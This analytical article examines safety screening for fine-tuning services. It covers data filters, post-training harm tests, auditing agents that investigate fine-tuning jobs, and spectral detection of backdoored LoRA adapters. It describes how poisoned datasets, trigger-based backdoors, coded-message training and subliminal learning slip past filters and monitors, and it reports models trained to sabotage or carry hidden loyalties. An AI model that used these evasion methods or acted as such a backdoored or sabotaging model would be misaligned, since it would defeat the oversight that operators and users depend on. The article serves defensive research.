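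A content filter can also miss harmful data. The obedience training data from Qi and colleagues would meet OpenAI's minimum of 10 examples, and it contained nothing explicitly toxic. Nor can a content filter detect wrong labels, such as those in Lelle's poisoned examples.

Filters may also discourage customers from protecting their own models. A customer worried about losing safeguards might add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. One participant in the February 2026 thread warned that OpenAI's initial scan can reject a file for this. If so, the scan blocks some of the examples that would help the model pass the later test.

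### Testing the finished model

After training, Azure simulates conversations with the new model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. Microsoft says it tests base models the same way. If the model produces harmful content at an unacceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy it and again pays nothing for the training run.

The result depends on two thresholds. Azure's risk metrics include a defect rate, which Microsoft defines as the percentage of test items whose severity exceeds a certain level. In a hypothetical test of 200 conversations, if the model's answers were too violent in 8, the defect rate for violence would be 4%. The model would fail if the limit were 3% and pass if it were 5%. Raising the severity level would also change the result, since fewer of the 8 answers would count.

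Azure keeps only the evaluation's final verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". Microsoft presents this as a privacy protection, along with running the evaluation in a private workspace for each customer. But if a model that passed later causes harm, investigators won't have the test conversations to review.

OpenAI's test has more categories. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13, several of which overlap:

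- violence
- sexual content, with a separate category for content involving minors
- hate, with a separate category for hate that includes threats
- threatening harassment
- instructions for self-harm, and statements of an intent to self-harm
- advice on illicit acts, such as how to shoplift
- other advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- propaganda, meaning praise or help for a prohibited ideology
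- sensitive data, and highly sensitive data

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI's extra categories matter because a model that readily explains how to commit fraud could fail the test for illicit advice, whereas fraud does not clearly belong to any of Azure's four categories.

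Naming the failed categories helps an honest customer decide what to fix, and OpenAI suggests using them to choose additional training data. Naming them also gives a dishonest customer some feedback for the next attempt. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, because a model that passes the checks may still be unsuitable for a particular use.

Neither company's documentation gives the test prompts, the numerical thresholds or the error rates. Keeping the prompts secret makes sense, since a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse exactly those requests and comply with others. The case for withholding error rates is weaker, because either company could report, without revealing the prompts, what share of deliberately harmful fine-tunes its test catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how good either test is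 or which is better.

### What a fixed test can find

These tests are best at detecting broad losses of safety. Almost any reasonable set of harmful prompts would expose the model that Qi and colleagues trained on harmful examples. A category test can also catch accidental damage, such as the weakened refusals that Cao and colleagues found after training on the harmless Alpaca dataset. Many of those models still refused some requests, so how much of the damage the test catches depends on its thresholds.

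Behavior outside the categories is harder to catch. Security holes in code, for example, are not among OpenAI's 13 categories. But a model fine-tuned on insecure code, like those Betley and colleagues trained, might still fail if the test included the kinds of ordinary questions that led their models to give violent answers.

Backdoors are even harder to detect. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that both the dataset and the finished model may look harmless to an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger. More test prompts help catch random misbehavior. If a model misbehaved at random on one request in 1,000, a test with 200 prompts would miss the problem 82% of the time, but a test with 3,000 would miss it only 5% of the time. More prompts do not help much with a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because prompts without the phrase reveal nothing about it. A vocabulary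 of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which is too many to test.

If a model misbehaves whenever a conversation turns to a certain subject, a varied test may include that subject by chance. Lelle's trigger is harder to hit by accident because it is a citation of a technical standard, which nobody would think to put in a test about hate or self-harm. Even if a test did include it, no content filter would mark the resulting label, "benign", as severe.

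### When the same data gets a different verdict

In October 2025, a customer posted *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* on OpenAI's forum. The customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn data analysis requests into step-by-step plans, and a new model had failed the safety test. The customer then retrained on an earlier dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and reported that the retrained model also failed.

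Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and recommended waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job, but didn't explain what had gone wrong. The reply referred to OpenAI in the third person, so it may not have been an official statement. In another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a customer got the same answer from the same person and asked for a release note describing the fix, but the person had nothing to add.

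The reply implies that OpenAI was at fault, which is plausible given the dataset's subject, but chance could also produce a similar reversal. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a prompt safely on one attempt and harmfully on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) investigated this kind of variation in 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models, including differences between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Cao and colleagues also found that the seed alone sometimes decided the outcome.

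A model close to a threshold is especially likely to pass one test and fail the next. Suppose a category has 100 prompts and allows at most 5 harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 4% of the time is within the limit on average but would exceed it in about 21% of tests. Testing many categories makes this worse. If a harmless model had a 2% chance of failing each of 13 categories, and the results were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%. OpenAI may well have chosen thresholds that avoid this. Without published figures, a customer whose model fails cannot tell whether to change the data or try again.

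A fine-tuning job can fail the safety check without the model having been judged unsafe. Several customers in the February 2026 thread had the same internal error with unrelated datasets, which suggests a fault in the test service. The service apparently recovered, but a later thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, reports three more failed runs on two other models. Counting every failed job as an unsafe model would therefore overestimate how many unsafe models customers make.

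### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Existing customized models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. For many customers that will be January 14, 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, eight days after it accepts the last new fine-tuning jobs.

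The most detailed public description of a hosted safety test will therefore soon apply to almost nothing. A customized GPT-4.1 runs only on a company's servers, so refusing to deploy it prevents its use. Microsoft also does not let customers download models they fine-tune for its serverless service, in which Microsoft runs the model and the customer sends it requests. But customers who want a custom model can also turn to services that fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. If a model fails a safety test there, the customer can repeat the training with another company or on a rented computer.

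A test would still be worthwhile for an open-weight service because many safety losses are accidental, and an honest customer would want to know about them. The test would also keep the service from running a harmful model itself, but the service could not assume that a blocked model would stay out of use.

### Services for open-weight models

The documented conditions for deployment vary a great deal between services:

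| Service | What it checks or requires before deployment |
|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Training data and simulated conversations, in four harm categories |
| OpenAI | Training data, then the model's answers in 13 harm categories |
| Together AI, for uploaded adapters | Safetensors format and a compatible base model |
| Fireworks AI, for uploaded adapters | The required files, a rank from 4 to 64 and supported layer types |

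Together AI and Fireworks AI document only technical conditions for the upload checks they call "validation." Together AI, for example, rejects adapters whose rank or layer types it doesn't support. Fireworks AI runs a sample picture through any model that accepts images to find missing or inconsistent configuration files. An adapter that removes every safeguard could pass all of these checks, since they only establish that the file will run.

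An uploaded adapter comes without its training data, so the service has no data to filter. The number of adapters also makes screening difficult. Together AI lets a customer attach several adapters trained on its platform to one running base model and choose between them for each request. A test of the base model would not cover the adapters, so each would need its own test.

Models on Fireworks are private by default, but customers can also publish them in a public catalog, where anyone with an account can deploy them. The service then acts partly as a model hub, and other people may run a model without knowing how its owner trained it.

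According to a Hugging Face guide, Together AI customers can download a model they have trained or send it to Hugging Face. They can also start with a model from Hugging Face instead of one from Together AI's own catalog. That starting model may already lack safeguards, so a test that measured only how much the training had weakened refusals could miss the problem.

Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is similarly open. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to download a trained model, merge it into its base model or convert it to a standard LoRA adapter. One command uploads the adapter to Hugging Face, where it is private by default, according to the company. The company's terms make customers responsible for ensuring that they use datasets legally, and the terms describe no filter on training data or safety test of finished models.

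Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for running and customizing AI models. It is closer to OpenAI's arrangement in that AWS stores and manages the models customers fine-tune there, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. But Bedrock also lets customers import custom models, as Educative's *Fine-Tuning Options on Bedrock* notes.

### Monitoring how customers use a model

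A service can also monitor use after deployment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' training data, prompts and outputs, by automated or manual review. The company may remove any of this material, and it can suspend a customer immediately if, for example, it reasonably determines that the customer has broken its rules or poses a security risk to others.

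The wording leaves the company free to review everything or nothing. Tinker may be monitored, but a customer or regulator could not rely on the terms as evidence that it is. AWS is similarly vague, saying that Bedrock "may implement automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find possible violations of its policies.

Monitoring has one clear advantage over testing before deployment. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to send the trigger, so the service then has both the trigger and the model's response. An output filter has a reasonable chance of detecting a response that gives instructions for making a weapon. It would probably miss a false "benign" from Lelle's adapter, because the monitor would have to assess the message independently to recognize the error.

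Monitoring also requires the service to be running the model. After a download, Thinking Machines Lab can no longer see prompts or outputs, although its rules still apply. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers anyone who downloads or uses weights released by the company, including modified versions. The policy prohibits sexual content involving minors, help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and removing safeguards to produce prohibited content. For models from other developers, customers must follow those developers' terms, to which Thinking Machines Lab is not a party.

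Enforcement then depends on somebody discovering and reporting the misuse. The company can still close the account. Customers ordinarily have 30 days after a contract ends to export their data and weights, but the company doesn't promise this to customers it expels for breaking the rules. Losing the export period only matters if the customer hasn't already downloaded the adapter.

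## Auditing agents that examine a fine-tuning job

A fixed safety test puts the same questions to every customized model. The company that trained the model could ask better questions, because the customer's data often contains clues about what the model will do and when. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an auditing agent for this, a language model that uses tools to investigate another model and reports a risk score. With all its tools, the agent flagged harmful fine-tuning jobs 56.2% of the time and harmless ones 1% of the time.

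### Datasets that are harmless example by example

Most filters for training data judge each example separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call this pointwise detection and argue that it can never be enough, because the harm may lie in a pattern across examples. For example, a dataset could contain 1,000 polite, reasonable job references in which every lukewarm one is about a woman. Someone reading a single reference would find nothing wrong with it, but a model trained on all 1,000 may learn to rate women lower. A stricter filter would not help, because any one of the lukewarm references could have come from an unbiased collection, and a filter that rejected it would reject honest data too.

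To show that this matters in practice, Davies and colleagues built datasets in which every example paired an acceptable request with an answer the original model might well have given. The datasets passed OpenAI's screening, and the models trained on them answered multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation in replies that looked innocent. The team also built a stronger monitor, which caught older attacks but missed these.

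A dataset doesn't have to resemble the harm it causes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have induced broad misalignment even with harmless or unrelated training data.

Egler and colleagues assembled eight harmful jobs from earlier research:

- the ten obedience examples from Qi and colleagues
- 1,000 helpful answers that share one instruction, which later weakens the model's refusals
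- the insecure code from Betley and colleagues
- a version of that code in which a trigger controls the bad behavior
- two datasets that teach the model to communicate in code, one of which looks like gibberish and the other like poetry
- number sequences written by a misaligned model, which can pass on its traits to a model trained on them (subliminal learning)
- 990 ordinary examples mixed with the ten obedience examples

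They also trained models on five harmless datasets. Two, Alpaca and HelpSteer, were general collections. The other three contained protein sequences linked to diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that the user had openly requested for teaching. All 13 models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, trained through OpenAI's service.

OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. It flagged some examples in the two datasets adapted from HelpSteer, but it also flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer itself. In the mixed dataset, it flagged some examples, but none of the ten harmful ones.

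### The agent and its tools

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, working from written instructions without any special training. Egler and colleagues chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to deal with certain weapons topics or with coded messages. The agent had six tools:

- reading the training data, one example at a time
- summarizing the whole dataset, for which a smaller model reads it in chunks and copies out anything suspicious
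- sending the same message to the model from before training and the model from after it
- running a fixed benchmark of 330 harmful requests on either model
- running an adapted version of that benchmark, for example with an instruction or trigger found in the training data
- running Python code, mostly to encode and decode messages

The agent uses these in any order until it has enough evidence, then writes a report with a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserve 0 to 2 for models that behave safely throughout and 9 or 10 for severe, systematic failures. A score at or above the chosen threshold flags the job.

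The design builds on earlier agents that Anthropic used to look for hidden behavior in its own models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of these agents uncovered 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. An investigator in that kind of exercise can assume there is something to find, but an agent that screens customers' jobs also has to recognize when nothing is wrong.

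The before-and-after comparison helps with this, but it relies on the starting model being safe. Egler and colleagues assume it is, which is reasonable for a company customizing its own model but less so for one that accepts outside models.

### One audit from start to finish

In its audit of the obedience job, the agent read the training examples and noticed that they told the model to adopt a persona that follows every instruction, although the tasks themselves were harmless. It suspected that the persona would switch off the model's refusals. To find out, it ran the harmful requests with the persona instruction and again with an ordinary one, and compared the customized model with the original. These were the shares of harmful answers:

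| | Ordinary instruction | Persona instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0% | 0% |
| After training | 10% | 84% |

The original model gave no harmful answers even with the persona instruction, so the instruction alone was not the cause. Without the instruction, the customized model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, not far above the 7.33% that the agent measured for the model trained on harmless Alpaca data. A test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed most of the damage. The rate reached 84% only when the customized model received the persona instruction, which the agent would not have known to try without reading the data. The agent gave the job a score of 9.

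Only ten of the 1,000 examples in the mixed dataset were harmful, so an agent that read 20 at random would miss all ten about 82% of the time. The agent first found them with the summary tool, then tested the persona as before. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 51% of requests with the persona and 2.33% without it. The original model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of requests with the persona.

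### Detection rates and what they rest on

For each combination of tools, Egler and colleagues ran 20 independent audits of each of the 13 models. This gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates, along with the AUROC:

| Tools | At 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
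| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, queries, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, queries, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, queries, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, queries, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
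| All of the above plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An agent that could question the models but not see the data did little better than chance. An agent that read the data without running any tests did better, and slightly outperformed the fixed benchmark at a 1% false positive rate. Replacing the fixed benchmark with the adapted one, while keeping the other tools the same, gave the clearest evidence for letting the data guide the tests. Detection rose from 35.6% to 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 1.9% to 45.3% with no false positives.

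More tools did not always help. Adding the summary and Python to the tool combination with the highest AUROC raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 47.7% to 56.2% but lowered the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.811. Both can happen at once because the AUROC compares every harmful audit with every harmless one, while detection at a strict threshold depends only on the highest scores.

The two measures can rank agents differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose two agents each audit ten harmful and ten harmless jobs. Agent A gives six of the harmful jobs a score of 9, the other four a 3, and every harmless job a 5. With a threshold of 9, it catches 60% of the harmful jobs and raises no false alarms, but its AUROC is only 0.60. Agent B gives every harmful job a 7, nine harmless jobs a 4, and the last harmless job a 9. Its AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful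 jobs also flags that last harmless one. A service that can tolerate very few false alarms would do better with agent A.

Something similar seems to have happened in the study. Extra tools gave the agent firmer evidence against harmful models, which raised those models' scores, but also helped it find faults in some harmless models.

The 56.2% figure is fragile, however. It uses a threshold of 9, which one of the 100 harmless audits reached. If the scores were whole numbers, a second harmless audit with a 9 would have doubled the false positive rate to 2%. A service that insisted on 1% would then have needed a threshold of 10, at which the agent caught only 6.2%. The same sensitivity to the threshold probably explains why the row above, with the same tools except Python, shows only 4.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate. Python is unlikely to have made the agent 13 times better, since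 the two combinations are almost equal at a 5% false positive rate.

The false positive rate is also uncertain. Even if the 100 harmless audits were independent, one false alarm among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. But the audits were 20 repeats on each of five models, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would treat a sixth. A typical customer's data might also cause fewer false alarms, because Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult harmless jobs. The detection rate likewise depends on the choice of attacks, and a real service would not receive these eight in equal numbers.

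### Missed attacks and doubtful false alarms

With all its tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected each kind of attack in at least some audits. The backdoored model received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included material about such "sleeper agents", which would make the danger easier to recognize.

The agent also did well on the coded datasets, which content filters cannot read. It worked out the code from a few examples, wrote a harmful request in it and sent the request to both the original model and the customized one. The original model gave a confused reply, while the customized model replied in the same code with harmful instructions. The poetic code was harder to detect because the agent had to keep track of words across a longer text.

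Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect because the harm isn't visible in the training data, which is just lists of numbers. In one audit, the model gave harmful answers to 4.33% of requests after training, compared with 5.33% before, so the benchmark showed no problem. The agent still scored the model 6, mainly because the model continued some harmful word sequences, although the original model did this too. That score would not have been enough to flag the job, and the evidence for it was poor.

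In other cases the agent found good evidence but gave too low a score. One report on the insecure-code model described several serious kinds of security hole and an 11% rate of harmful answers on the benchmark. The agent considered the problem mostly limited to programming and gave the model an 8, so a service with a threshold of 9 would have approved it.

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. The agent gave the protein model a 6 after finding that it would analyze a sequence's potential as a weapon, which the original model refused to do. It gave the Kashmiri model a 4 because that model tried to answer questions about bombs in Kashmiri, though its replies were mostly gibberish. Egler and colleagues treat both jobs as harmless because nobody designed them to cause harm. A company deciding whether to run the protein model would still want to know that it does this kind of analysis.

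A more capable agent could make this worse, since a determined investigator can get many models to misbehave. In one audit of the Alpaca model, the agent lightly scrambled a request for ways to destroy property. The original model decoded the request and refused, while the customized model supplied a short, rather obvious list. This is a loss of safety, but hardly a reason to block a customer. The agent is told to consider whether an answer could cause real harm, but its score combines intent and severity in one number, which makes a 6 hard to interpret. With separate scores, a service could tell whether it was dealing with an attacker or with a customer who needed help repairing a model.

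### Repeated audits, costs and evasion

The agent's score for the same model could vary from one audit to the next. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits and gave the reports to another copy of the agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before choosing a final score. With only the training data and model queries, this method detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit using the same tools. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 50.7%, compared with 20.3% for a single audit.

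The improvement is large and required no new tools. One agent may fixate on a strange example, which is easier to notice when reading ten reports. There were no false positives, but the harmless models were the same five as before, so other customers' harmless models could still be flagged.

A single audit with these two tools took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1, less than 1% of the study's average price of $120 for a fine-tuning job. Ten audits plus the final review would cost at least $10. But Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on training with ten harmful examples. A service that audited every job that small would spend more on the audit than it earned from the training, unless it set a minimum charge.

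Detection also depends on which model serves as the auditor. With access to training data and model queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, correctly gave harmless jobs low scores but failed to elicit the harmful behavior in harmful ones.

An adaptive attacker might write data that the agent cannot understand, or include text meant to mislead it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They say the agent is not yet ready for deployment because attackers could still often evade it. Its investigations were fairly short, and it could not hold multi-turn conversations or examine the model's internals.

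### Newer auditors and harder datasets

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) suggests that better language models can now recognize some of these datasets just by reading them. It asked recent models to look for hidden malicious intent in several datasets. The models reliably flagged the obedience examples and the dataset with the shared instruction, both of which had scored 0% on OpenAI's moderation tool. However, nearly all of the models found nothing in a newer dataset that also weakens refusals. Detecting published attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a model can detect the next one, especially if it was trained on the papers that describe them.

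Training data is most useful to auditors when the harmful behavior is narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained rank-16 LoRA adapters that made Qwen models encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favored that politician. Auditors without the data could barely tell these models from ordinary ones unless they knew which politician to ask about. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and identified harmful ones even when they made up only 3.125% of the dataset.

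A sample of 100 conversations from that dataset would contain about three harmful ones on average, and none about 4% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flagged even a few of the other 97, false alarms would outnumber real finds, which helps explain why its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) fell as the harmful data became rarer. These harmful conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, so each was recognizable by itself. The experiment is good evidence for searching large datasets, but it doesn't show that the monitor could find a pattern spread across innocent examples.

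*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attempts the more ambitious task of predicting from the data what a model will learn, before anyone trains it. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase one kind of failure. Leading models did badly when asked directly, with AUROCs ranging from 0.48 to 0.65, the highest from Claude Opus 4.6.

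Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into parts. An agent based on GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a report on anything that might corrupt the model. A second step uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes the model toward the failure in question, and how strongly it pushes toward any failure at all. The system also uses how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model showed it before training. It combines the four signals by logistic regression:

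p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

Here s₁ to s₄ are the signals, the w's are weights learned from earlier runs, and p is the predicted probability of the failure. On five stronger models and datasets that were not in those runs, the system's AUROC was 0.801. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four signals, so most of the gain seems to come from the signals rather than the formula. But the formula gave much more realistic probabilities.

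The forecasts were still far from certain. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure appeared and 0 if not), was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases ended in a failure, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

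The same signals helped a classifier find harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Removing suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, often improved the trained models' multiple-choice results, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. At present, a forecast like this is better suited to choosing which jobs to audit fully than to rejecting a customer's data outright.

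Some datasets may defeat any check that only examines the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a dataset that gave models a hidden preference, such as one for a particular country or politician, but contained no obvious reference to it. The effect survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including one that used a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked to remove suspicious examples and another that had a model reword every answer. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected the preference, but were less successful when it depended on a trigger.

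Tests of the model can find problems that a reader of the data would miss. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained a LoRA adapter that prompts other customized models to describe what they have learned. In seven of nine models trained on coded messages, it revealed the loss of refusals at least once without using the training data, though it never mentioned the codes. Its average success rate was 57.8%, but success meant that one of five guesses described the behavior correctly, so this figure is not comparable with the 56.2% from Egler and colleagues.

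A person can also work with the agent and check its conclusions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an auditing agent together identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so finding them was easier than finding a backdoor. Human review of every fine-tuning job would be expensive, but a service could reserve it for the few that an agent scores as high-risk.

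## Finding backdoors from the weights alone

Auditing agents work best when they can read the training data, but hubs and services that run other people's adapters do not have it. They can run an adapter on test inputs, but a backdoor stays hidden unless one of those inputs contains the trigger. The weights contain the backdoor either way, so several research teams have tried to detect backdoored adapters from the weights alone. Their detectors are nearly perfect on the kinds of backdoor used to calibrate them, but range from very good to worse than chance on other kinds.

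### Why a backdoor might show up in the singular values

Ordinary fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, changes many behaviors a little, so the update should spread over many directions. A backdoor is a much simpler rule. In an example from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the adapter writes "HACKED" whenever the token (a word or part of a word) "cf" appears in the input. The update can store this rule using one input direction for the trigger and one output direction for the response. If the rule is strong, one singular value of the update should be clearly larger than the rest.

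Two formulas measure this. Energy concentration is the largest singular value's share of the total:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Spectral entropy measures how evenly all the singular values share the total:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Suppose an update has singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 10, so the energy concentration is 0.80. The shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which contribute 0.18, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15 to the entropy, for a total of 0.71. Four equal singular values would give a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible for four values. If the hypothesis is right, backdoored adapters will have higher concentration and lower entropy than harmless ones.

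A weak backdoor can have the opposite effect. A harmless update with singular values of 8, 4, 2 and 1 has a concentration of 0.53 and an entropy of 1.14. If a backdoor adds a fifth direction with a singular value of 1, the concentration falls to 0.50 and the entropy rises to 1.30. A harmless adapter that teaches a simple rule, such as ending every answer with a company slogan, might also look much like a backdoored one.

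Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Luong and Chen (2026) as support for the hypothesis. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* tested whether training a LoRA adapter on clean data would remove a backdoor already present in the base model. It usually did not, partly because the adapter's largest singular values were far smaller than those of the base model's matrices. Luong and Chen did not measure the singular values of adapters that contain a backdoor themselves, so the hypothesis still needs direct evidence.

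### From an adapter to 20 numbers

The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines four matrices in layer 21 of the model, called the attention projections. Attention is the part of a layer that lets the model use information from earlier in the text. The query and key projections determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and the value and output projections determine what information the layer takes from them.

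The first step is to shrink each update without changing its singular values. A standard method called QR decomposition splits B into Q_B, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R_B. Doing the same to A after swapping its rows and columns gives Q_A and R_A. The update is then

ΔW = BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

Q_B and Q_A affect only the directions of the update, so the core matrix, R_B R_Aᵀ, has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW. For example, let B be the column (3, 4) and A the row (0, 2). B has length 5 and A has length 2, so the core is the single number 10, which is also the only nonzero singular value of BA. For a rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the core has 256 entries instead of almost 17 million.

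The detector then computes five statistics for each projection:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the update
- energy concentration
- spectral entropy
- kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values stand out from the rest

Four projections with five statistics each give 20 numbers. The detector puts them on a common scale by subtracting each one's average in the calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, if the average concentration were 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a concentration of 0.80 would become 3. A logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

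The first version of the detector added the four projections' updates together and computed only five statistics from the sum, so a sharp peak in one projection could be hidden by the other three. Keeping the projections separate also helps because the most informative statistic differs between model families.

### A perfect test result

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated one detector each for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. They calibrated each detector on 400 benign (harmless) adapters and 100 poisoned ones, then tested it on another 50 of each. In all three families, every poisoned test adapter scored above every benign one, and the detectors made no errors.

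The first version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reported 97% accuracy on a single Llama model. Its detector flagged 48 of 50 poisoned adapters and 1 of 50 benign ones. The abstract gives the false positive rate as less than 2%, although 1 in 50 is exactly 2%.

The first version also contains an example of a poisoned adapter whose numbers cannot be right. The largest singular value is 8.5 and makes up 92% of the sum of the singular values, so the sum must be about 9.2. But the Frobenius norm is given as 12.3, and it can never exceed that sum. The example may only have been meant to illustrate the calculation, but it is not evidence of what a real backdoored adapter looks like.

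A perfect result on 50 benign adapters does not show that false alarms are very rare. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that 50 independently chosen benign adapters all pass is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless adapters would still have a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none in a sample of 50. The upper limit on the false positive rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore 5.8%. For larger samples with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of adapters. The same calculation applies to the 50 poisoned adapters, so the true detection rate could be as low as 94.2%.

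On a hub with 10,000 harmless adapters, a false positive rate of 5.8% would mean 580 false alarms. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the researchers would need to test at least 299 benign adapters without a false positive, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Combining the three families gives 150 benign adapters and a limit of about 2%, but that limit applies to the average of the three detectors, and any one of them could be worse.

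These limits also assume that the test adapters are a random sample of those the detector will encounter. In the first version, the benign test adapters were trained on four standard datasets of instructions, mathematics problems and reading questions. A hub also has adapters for role-play, translation and many other purposes, and some give a model narrow habits that might look like backdoors.

### How closely the test matched the calibration

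The poisoned test adapters contained the same types of backdoor as the calibration adapters. In the first version, half had a rare token as the trigger and half had a particular phrase or pattern, and the researchers poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The perfect result is good evidence that the detector can recognize other backdoors of these types, but the test didn't measure how it would do with a backdoor that someone else designed.

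A detector for one model family cannot be reused unchanged for another. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters and compared adapters by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Similarity averaged 0.322 between adapters from the same family and −0.154 between adapters from different families. Backdoors shifted the statistics consistently within a family, but the choice of base model affected them more. A service would therefore need a new set of labeled adapters for each family it supports.

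How well benign and poisoned adapters separate also depends on the layer. To compare layers, the researchers averaged four measures of separation, each rescaled so that the best tested setting got 1 and the worst got 0. With rank-16 adapters, this score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. A backdoor that mostly affects early layers might therefore be much harder to detect.

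Rank made less difference. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16, and 0.75 for rank 32. The first version warned that a backdoor could be indistinguishable from noise at rank 32, but the later measurements suggest that this is a smaller problem than choosing the wrong layer.

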